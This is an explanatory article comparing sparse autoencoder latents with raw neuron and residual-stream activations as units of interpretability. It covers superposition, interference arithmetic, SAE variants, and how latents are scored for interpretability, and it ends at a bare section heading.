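# Sparse autoencoder latents versus raw activations: which are more interpretable, and why

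## What are raw activations, neurons and sparse autoencoder latents?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network holds at one point in its processing and rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. These entries are the SAE's latents. Ideally, each latent stands for something a person can name. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a latent in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

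The case for SAEs is that their latents should be easier to understand than the network's own activations. Training an SAE might uncover features that nobody could have read off the network's own coordinates. Or it might mostly remove noise and overlap from the readings of directions that were already there, while staying close to the original signal. Telling these apart requires knowing exactly what the latents are compared with, which varies between papers more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

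### One token through a transformer block

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its activation vector. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately.

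Suppose the model has reached the token "bridge", and the vector h enters a block. Attention computes a new vector of the same length from "bridge" and the tokens before it, and adds this to h. The MLP reads the result, h′, and adds a vector of its own:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both parts add to the vector without overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum of the original token and everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

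Inside the MLP there are two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them:

n = σ(W₁h′ + b₁)

MLP(h′) = W₂n + b₂

The first matrix computes one weighted sum of the stream for each hidden unit. The function σ then acts on each sum separately. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Each entry of n is a neuron, and there are typically about four times as many neurons as residual-stream coordinates. The second matrix gives every neuron a fixed output direction, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. (Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, in which a neuron's value is the product of two readings. The multiplication still happens entry by entry.)

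A researcher could take a vector for "bridge" from three places in this block: the residual stream, the hidden neurons n, or the MLP's output W₂n + b₂, which has the same number of entries as the residual stream and combines the contributions of all the neurons. The place the researcher chooses is called the activation site.

### Which coordinates mean something

The architecture treats the coordinates at these sites differently. Every component that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, so the choice of coordinates there is arbitrary. If we apply any rotation R to the stream h, rotate everything written to the stream in the same way, and replace each reading matrix W with WRᵀ, each layer still receives WRᵀRh = Wh, because RᵀR is the identity. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part of a block, complicates the argument only slightly.) The model's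 behaviour is unchanged, but coordinate 17 now holds a mixture of the old coordinates. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything. The same is true of the MLP's output, which is added directly to the stream.

This trick fails for the neurons because σ acts on each one separately, so we can reorder them without changing the model, but we can't mix them. For example, if two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

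In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "privileged basis" for a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way, and they typically reserve "neuron" for the coordinates of such a basis. They add that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, though it may well not be.

In trained models, some residual coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. A random rotation made the pattern disappear, so it belonged to the individual coordinates. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and, less certainly, rounding error. They provisionally attributed the pattern to Adam, the standard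 training algorithm, which rescales the update to each stored weight separately. In a matrix-fitting experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left plain gradient descent's the same up to rounding error, which is consistent with that explanation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with random rotations built in, and these performed just as well. The special coordinates therefore look like a side effect of training, and they give little reason to expect residual coordinates to have readable meanings.

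Papers use "the neuron basis", "the default basis" and "raw activations" for different things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs on the hidden neurons of a one-layer transformer, so the neurons they compare with latents are units that the architecture singles out. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream, where their "default basis" consists of stream coordinates with negative values set to zero. That baseline is much easier to beat than hidden neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier research on circuits (the parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour) had used MLP outputs, not hidden neurons, as the raw baseline.

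Another raw baseline is a direction that a researcher computes for a chosen concept from labelled examples, rather than an existing coordinate. The usual method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation vector of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it. This method needs labels, which an SAE does not, but the direction is equally raw in the sense that finding it doesn't require training a new network.

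### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Although neurons have a privileged basis, many are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can infer little about what the model is processing from knowing that this neuron is active.

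The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. On this view an activation vector is a sum

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is present. Almost all the aⱼ are zero on any one token, since most text has nothing to do with, say, bridges. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles.

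The price of the overlap is interference. Suppose every fⱼ has length one, and we measure feature j by projecting x onto its direction:

fⱼ·x = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

The first term is the one we want, and the rest come from other active features. If "bridge" overlaps with "tunnel" by 0.1, and "tunnel" is present at strength 8, then "bridge" gets a reading of 0.8 on text with no bridge in it. When few features are active at once, there are few unwanted terms and they are usually small.

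Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in training. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When the features were active less often, the network represented more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. This happened only with a ReLU at the output; a purely linear version never stored more features than it had dimensions. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these experiments.

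Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron's axis would cut across many feature directions, but neurons can also become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's successor perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on two inputs.

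*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. It also notes that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Readable latents are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that an SAE has discovered features the network represents in overlapping directions, rather than reorganized the activations into a more readable form.

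### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to reverse the sum above. Given only a large collection of activation vectors x, it has to find a set of directions and, for each vector, the few that are active. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations would produce the same x, and the problem is solvable only because the right combination should be sparse. Even then, solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method. A stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has a structure much like an MLP layer's and should be about as powerful.

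The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent. The SAE projects x onto this direction and adds a bias, and the rule g then determines whether the latent fires and how strongly. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its value in z. Apart from the bias, x̂ has the same form as the superposition sum, with the latents' values in place of the aⱼ and the decoder directions in place of the fⱼ. Cunningham and colleagues required each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same. Bricken and colleagues let them differ, since the best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best one for reconstructing it.

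Many papers call these hidden units "features". "Latent" is a more careful term because it doesn't assume that the unit corresponds to anything the network represents.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises a lack of sparsity, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Neither term involves human labels or what later layers do with x, so any meaning in the latents is a by-product of compressing the vectors well.

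The designs differ mostly in g and S. Early SAEs used ReLU for g and the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty, for S. Because this penalty grows with the size of each value as well as with the number of active latents, it makes the values too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For example, suppose one latent alone accounts for a component of size 10. Minimising (10 − z)² + λz gives z = 10 − λ/2, so with λ = 2 the latent's value is 9 instead of 10.

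Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, avoided the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero, so the main loss contains only the reconstruction term. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used JumpReLU, which gives each latent i its own learned threshold θᵢ. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged and those below it become zero, which removes many of the weak, spurious readings that interference causes. The penalty S here counts the active latents. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing, so the ordinary gradient is zero, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

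If four latents have readings of 5.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −2.0 before g acts, ReLU keeps 5.0, 1.2 and 0.3, TopK with k = 2 keeps 5.0 and 1.2, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 2 keeps only 5.0. TopK keeps the same number of latents on every token, even when there is little to describe, while the number under JumpReLU varies. A later variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number per token is fixed.

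### Typical sizes

Two numbers describe most SAEs: the width, which is the number of latents, and L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used about 131,000 latents at each site they studied in Google's Gemma 2 9B. At the largest scale, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4's. Barez and colleagues report that widths of 2 to 16 times the length of the activation vector are common in more typical research.

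L0 is much smaller than the dictionary size. Barez and colleagues report that k usually ranges from 32 to 150 in TopK SAEs. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, less than 0.03% of even the smallest dictionary.

An SAE's width can overstate how many latents it uses, though, because some never fire. About 65% of Templeton and colleagues' 34 million latents were dead, compared with 7% in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which used extra measures to prevent this. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the original vector in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

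An SAE could score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction without revealing any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 (one active latent per input) could reconstruct everything by assigning a separate latent to every possible vector.

A transcoder is a sparse network with the same encoder-and-decoder design as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore approximate the MLP's computation, while an SAE's latents describe a vector at a single point in the model.

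### Understandable, used and useful

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires on negative film reviews. Asking whether the latent is interpretable could mean at least three things, and papers on SAEs often switch between these meanings.

When we ask whether a latent is interpretable, we might mean any of three things. The latent is understandable if a short description, such as "negative opinion of a film", correctly predicts when it fires on new text. The network uses the latent if it relies on that direction to process sentiment. The latent is useful if it helps with some task, such as sorting reviews or making the model write kinder ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call these properties semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility. They add recoverability,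 which is whether the method finds the true underlying structure. Researchers can check this directly only where they know that structure, as in synthetic data.

In practice, these properties do not always occur together. A latent can track sentiment closely enough to sort reviews even if no later layer uses it. A network could also rely on a direction that people can't understand because they have no concept for it.

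The natural way to test whether a model uses a latent is to change the latent's value and see whether the output changes as expected. This is better evidence than correlation, but it can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a direction combined two parts: one that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. Intervention can also miss a feature that the model does use, because a network with redundant pathways may produce the same output after a researcher deletes that feature.

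Usefulness depends on the task and the alternatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of information about a text's language. Someone who wants to control the language of a model's replies needs to strengthen this information, while someone building a search engine that matches documents across languages does better to remove it. In either case, the fair comparison is with the best method that works on the original activations, given the same labels and data.

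## How could a sparse autoencoder clean up existing directions?

A latent could be easier to understand than a neuron because its direction matches a single feature, while the neuron's axis mixes several. It could also have much the same direction as the neuron but stay at zero where the neuron takes a weak, spurious value. Someone reading the texts on which the unit fires would see an improvement in both cases, but the autoencoder would have discovered a better direction only in the first.

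### The strong and the modest reading

On the strong reading, SAEs recover features that superposition had hidden. The network stores a feature along a direction that no neuron lines up with, and training moves one of the SAE's decoder directions onto that direction. Cunningham and colleagues described their goal in these terms. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, state this reading's premise, that training for reconstruction and sparsity together should yield decoder directions that align with the network's true feature directions. Bricken and colleagues based their optimism on compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries.

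Some statistical evidence supports this view. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, note that SAEs compress activations more efficiently than either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, or random control directions with matched variances and correlations. They add that a good sparse reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the set of features is unique, complete or reflects the model's computation.

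On the modest reading, the directions mostly exist before training. The SAE denoises and decorrelates the values along them, and the reconstruction loss keeps its output near the original activation. This reading has no standard statement, but its parts appear in several papers:

- **Denoising.** *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the standard picture of superposition as one in which interference is noise for a nonlinear step to filter out.
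- **Directions that barely move.** Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its decoder directions are still near their random starting points. They hypothesise that small adjustments to those directions account for most of the improvement, an effect known as lazy training.
- **Directions the network already had.** Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that many transcoder features closely track single neurons.

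The last two parts differ on whether the "existing" directions are the SAE's random starting directions or the network's own neurons. The two meanings lead to some different predictions.

An SAE's reconstruction loss compares the original activation x with the sum of all the latents' contributions. It doesn't keep any single decoder direction near a neuron or near its starting point, and very different sets of directions could reach the same error. Whether individual directions stay close to where they started is therefore an empirical question.

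Both readings require the SAE to denoise, since even with exactly the right directions it must still determine which features are present. They differ over where the directions come from. To see how much denoising could achieve without discovering any directions, we can assume we already know every feature direction and ask how well we can recover the features.

### Where the noise comes from

The readout along fᵢ, meaning the projection of x onto it, is the feature's strength plus interference:

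fᵢ·x = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

To find the typical size of the interference, suppose k features are active, each at strength 1, and all feature directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions.

Choose coordinates so that fᵢ lies along the first axis. The overlap fᵢ·fⱼ is then just the first coordinate of fⱼ. The squares of the d coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/d. The overlap is positive as often as it is negative, so its mean is zero and its variance is 1/d. If feature i is absent, k independent overlaps contribute to its readout, and their variances add up to k/d. The interference therefore has a standard deviation of

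√(k/d)

If feature i is itself active, only the other k − 1 features interfere, and the standard deviation is √((k − 1)/d).

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the same formula and a bound for the worst case, in which every overlap has the same sign. With 100 active features in 2,304 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. Overlaps with random signs mostly cancel and leave interference of about 0.2, but 100 overlaps with the same sign would add up to about 2, twice the value we are trying to read.

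When k is reasonably large, the interference is roughly normal because it is a sum of many small independent terms. Elhage and colleagues make a similar observation about sums of many sparse variables. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for a very similar model, in which the directions have normally distributed coordinates. Readouts centre on 0 for absent features and about 1 for active ones. In both cases the spread is √(k/d), multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of x and is close to 1 when d is large.

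*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) separates two kinds of error that can occur with a threshold between 0 and 1. Interference can push an absent feature above the threshold (a false positive) or pull an active one below it (a false negative). False positives are the greater danger because almost all features are absent from any given input.

### A crowded case and a roomy one

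The table applies this to two cases, with sizes based on the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. The crowded case matches their synthetic data, which has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The roomy case matches an SAE that they trained on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B. This case assumes that each of the SAE's 73,728 latents is a real feature and that 100 are active, which is within the range of L0 values they used.

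| | Crowded case | Roomy case |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (d) | 100 | 2,304 |
| Active features (k) | 20 | 100 |
| Total features | 3,200 | 73,728 |
| Standard deviation of interference | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Active features that fire | 17 | 83 |
| Absent features that fire | 419 | 4.5 |
| Share of firings that are correct | 4% | 95% |

In the crowded case, the threshold of 0.5 is only 1.12 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds that about 13% of the time, so about 419 of the 3,180 absent features fire. About 87% of the active features, or 17 out of 20, also clear the threshold, but the false positives far outnumber them.

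In the roomy case, the threshold of 0.8 is 3.84 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds that about 6 times in 100,000, so on average only 4.5 of the 73,628 absent features fire. But 17 of the 100 active features also fall below the threshold.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal in the roomy case. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 would catch 99 of the 100 active features, but about 600 absent ones would fire too, so only 14% of firings would be correct. A researcher who read a sample of the texts on which one direction fires would then find that most have nothing to do with the feature, and the direction would look polysemantic. At 0.8, nearly all of the texts would fit. Since the direction is correct and unchanged in both cases, thresholding alone could, in principle, make it much more interpretable.

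In the crowded case, raising the threshold can't fix the readouts. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of correct firings only from 4% to 10%. At 1.5, about two thirds of firings are correct, but only two or three of the 20 active features still fire.

The cases differ mainly in the ratio k/d, which is 0.2 in the crowded case and 0.04 in the roomy one. The total number of features matters much less. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for SAEs, makes the same general point, that interference between feature directions shrinks with the square root of the dimension and grows only logarithmically with the number of features. If the roomy case had ten times as many features, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.91 would keep the number of false positives at 4.5, but a third of the active features would then fail to fire.

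Li and colleagues find a comparable benefit from well-chosen thresholds in a harder problem, where a layer has to detect every pair of features that are active together. When absent features vastly outnumber active ones, using the best threshold instead of the midpoint cuts the number of dimensions the layer needs by a factor of four.

In a real network, unlike in this model, nobody knows how many features there are, and features vary in strength. In the roomy case, a feature at half strength would exceed the threshold of 0.8 only about 7% of the time.

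Real features are also correlated, so interference between them is not pure noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that treating interference as noise is appropriate when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. When features often occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that interference reinforces the signal. For example, if texts about bridges usually mention rivers, and the two directions overlap positively, then the river feature's contribution to the bridge readout is decent evidence that there is a bridge. An SAE that removed this contribution would make the bridge latent more specific but discard information the network might be using.

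### Competition between overlapping directions

A threshold acts on each readout separately, which is a limitation when two directions overlap a lot. Suppose f₁ and f₂ have a cosine of 0.6, and the vector is exactly x = f₁. The plain readouts are

(f₁·x, f₂·x) = (1, 0.6)

The second value comes entirely from interference. Rebuilding the vector from these values would give f₁ + 0.6f₂, with a squared error of 0.36. The values (1, 0) rebuild it perfectly with only one active unit.

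Sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, finds these values by solving an optimisation problem for each vector. With an L1 penalty, it chooses non-negative z₁ and z₂ to minimise

‖x − z₁f₁ − z₂f₂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂)

The solution here is (1 − λ/2, 0), which is (1, 0) apart from the shrinkage that this penalty always causes. Matching pursuit, a simpler algorithm, shows why the coefficient on f₂ is 0. It takes the strongest readout, which is 1 along f₁, and subtracts that component from x. Nothing is left, so the readout along f₂, which was 0.6 only because f₂ resembles f₁, falls to 0.

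The example also shows that denoising doesn't have to change the activation. The vector x was exact, and the error was in the readout along f₂. Correcting that readout improves the reconstruction, so training to minimize reconstruction loss encourages this kind of denoising.

Competition also decorrelates the units. Suppose the strengths a₁ and a₂ vary independently across inputs, with equal variance. The plain readouts, a₁ + 0.6a₂ and 0.6a₁ + a₂, have a correlation of 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88. The texts with the highest values for one readout would therefore often have high values for the other, even though the two features are unrelated. If sparse coding recovers a₁ and a₂ themselves, the correlation disappears.

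Decorrelation can also mean whitening, an older and simpler method that removes correlations between the input coordinates and gives them equal variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) applies this standard step from classical sparse coding to sparse autoencoders. Whitening applies the same linear transformation to every vector, whereas competition depends on the vector, since f₂ loses to f₁ only when f₁ better explains that input.

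### Why one pass through the encoder is only an approximation

An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one pass instead of solving an optimisation problem for each vector. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the optimisation happens once, during training, instead of on every input. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the resulting code may be worse than the best sparse code, a shortfall called the amortisation gap.

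They also describe a formal sense in which an SAE denoises, building on work by Lubana and colleagues. Suppose each activation vector is a sparse sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise. Minimising the SAE's loss then amounts to searching for the most probable code under a prior that favours sparse codes. The noise is the part of the activation that the dictionary directions don't capture. Interference is separate from this noise, and the most probable code removes it by accounting for the overlaps between directions, as sparse coding did with f₁ and f₂.

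With only two directions, an encoder can cancel the overlap completely in a single pass. It can detect the second feature with the direction w₂ = (f₂ − 0.6f₁)/0.64, which gives a readout of 0 for f₁ and 1 for f₂. This is one reason to let the encoder and decoder directions differ. But w₂ has a length of 1.25, so it picks up 25% more interference from unrelated features.

When there are more features than dimensions, an encoder direction generally can't cancel its overlap with every other feature. In 2,304 dimensions, it has 2,304 numbers to adjust. Setting its own feature's readout to 1 uses one of these, so in general it can cancel its overlap with at most 2,303 other features. With 73,728 features, there are 73,727 others. The nonlinear step has to deal with the remaining interference, and a fixed threshold does this crudely. For example, with plain readouts for the earlier f₁ and f₂, the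 vectors x = f₁ and x = 0.6f₂ both give a readout of 0.6 along f₂. A threshold below 0.6 makes the second latent fire wrongly on f₁, while one above 0.6 makes it miss f₂ when f₂ is present at strength 0.6. Sparse coding gets both cases right because it uses the two readouts together.

TopK adds some competition between latents within a single pass. With k = 1, it keeps the larger readout and gets both of these vectors right. But it doesn't subtract anything and recompute the readouts. If both features are present at strength 1, the readouts are (1.6, 1.6), so each latent would be 60% too strong even with k = 2. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe the difference geometrically in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a plane, whereas the region where a TopK latent fires also depends on the other latents. They show that each design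 therefore builds in assumptions about how the network arranges its concepts, and can miss concepts that don't fit those assumptions.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap is unavoidable for the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity. Even where compressed sensing guarantees that the right code is recoverable, this encoder can't recover every sparse combination, because the values entering the nonlinearity span at most d dimensions. The proof concerns all possible combinations of features and doesn't show how large the gap is on the combinations that actually occur.

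*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders, meaning any methods for reading the features back, by the number of dimensions they need. A purely linear decoder that works for every combination of features needs a number nearly quadratic in k, the number of active features, which is on the order of 10,000 when k is 100. Sparse optimisation needs a number proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the total number of features. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 660 in the roomy case, well below the 2,304 dimensions available, and about 100 in the crowded case, right at the limit.

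A nonlinear step can help greatly if features are rare enough. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in a single dimension, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative, so that x = a₁ − a₂. Applying ReLU to x and to −x recovers both features whenever only one is active. The error approaches zero as the features become rarer, whereas any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

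O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap in synthetic data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from sparse coding matched the true feature values over 10% better than the SAE's. The researchers then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents each on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small language model. For 500 latents from each dictionary, they had a language model write and test a description of each latent. Latents from a standard SAE and from per-input sparse coding both had median scores of around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while latents from an SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder had a median of 0.83.

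This suggests that a better encoder can make latents more readable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner codes. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the directions changed too. The researchers also think their sparse coding run was poorly optimised. A more powerful encoder might also compute concepts that the model itself can't access, which is why Bricken and colleagues chose a weak one.

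### What each reading predicts

The strong and modest readings make different predictions about four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Strong reading | Modest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold neurons until they are as sparse as SAE latents | Latents remain much easier to understand | Most of the difference disappears |
| Fix an SAE's decoder directions at random values | Interpretability falls sharply | Interpretability falls only a little, if thresholds and competition do most of the work |
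| Compare latents with individual neurons | Most latents combine many neurons | Many latents closely match one neuron |
| Train the SAE again from a different random start | Both runs find the same directions | The runs agree on directions the network supplies, such as neurons, and differ elsewhere |

An SAE could contain some latents of each kind, so the results of these experiments are likely to be a matter of degree.

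Whether thresholding helps depends on how features overlap with the neuron's axis. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.9 with one feature and only small cosines with the rest. Nearly all its high activations will come from that feature, and a threshold will remove most activations from the others. If the neuron instead has a cosine of 0.45 with each of five features, all five produce equally strong activations and no threshold can separate them. The modest reading requires many neurons to be like the first example, and the strong reading requires most to be like the second.

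The experiment with random directions should be a severe test, because random directions are very unlikely to be close to the true ones. In 2,304 dimensions, even the best match among 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. If an SAE with random directions still scored well, it would be hard to attribute the score to recovered features. The two versions of the modest reading also predict different results. If the existing directions are the SAE's starting points, random directions should do almost as well as trained ones, but if they are the network's neurons, there is no particular reason to expect random directions to be readable. A high score could also mean that the measure of interpretability is too easy to satisfy.

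A close match with a neuron is unlikely to be a coincidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski require cosines above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Matches would show that training had recovered directions that already had a special role in the network. They wouldn't refute superposition in general, since a network might represent its most important features with one neuron each and superpose the rest.

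Repeat runs are harder to interpret. If the network has one true set of features and the SAE finds it, two runs should agree. But runs could disagree even if that set exists, because the SAE has too few latents for all the features and each run learns a different subset, or because training gets stuck in a poor solution. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because both runs might pick up clusters in the text, such as passages in the same language or format, whether or not the network treats them as features.

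## Do its latents score as more interpretable than raw coordinates?

In direct comparisons, sparse autoencoder latents have scored as more interpretable than neurons. The size of the gap depends on the test, and some tests give a unit a higher score simply for being sparse.

### How researchers score a unit

Most scores are based on a written description of a unit. Researchers run a large body of text through the network and record where the unit is active. They show some of the activating passages to a language model (the explainer), which writes a short description such as "units of measurement". A second model (the judge) uses this description to predict how the unit behaves on new passages. The unit's autointerpretation (autointerp) score measures how accurate those predictions are.

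The judge's task varies. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token, and the score is typically the correlation between predicted and actual values. In detection, the judge only decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the unit. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026) that simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a large language model to give meaningful results, while the other two tasks are simpler for both models and people. Templeton and colleagues also had the judge rate how well a description fits the text where a latent fires, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

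All of these scores depend on the description as well as the unit. A low score may mean that the unit is incoherent, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the pattern is hard to put into a sentence. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by scoring latents without descriptions. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from non-activating ones after seeing other examples.

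Their main test is intruder detection. The evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that doesn't. For a latent that responds to units of measurement, four passages might mention weights and durations, while the fifth is about walking a dog. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, with accuracy above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Paulo and Belrose mostly did better than Claude, so it wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

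They also propose a test that needs less compute, in which a small model turns each passage into a vector. The score reflects whether the vectors of activating passages are closer to one another than to those of other passages. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores, about the same as fuzzing (0.77) and intruder detection by a language model (0.75). Detection had a much lower correlation, at 0.48. Different autointerp scores are not interchangeable, and a result based on detection alone deserves more caution. Paulo and Belrose tested no neurons, so their results compare scoring methods but don't show whether latents are more interpretable than raw coordinates.

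Other checks on language-model judges have been broadly reassuring. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, the judge GPT-5-mini matched people's answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably the better guide, since two judges can agree very often if both usually give the more common answer. Scores from the larger GPT-5 correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE training method.

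With images, researchers can use existing human labels instead of a judge. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match groups of latents to concepts already labelled in a dataset, then change those attributes and check whether the matched latents respond. They found that widening SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, can weaken this response. However, this approach can only recognise concepts that someone has labelled.

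### Strong activations, weak activations and firing rates

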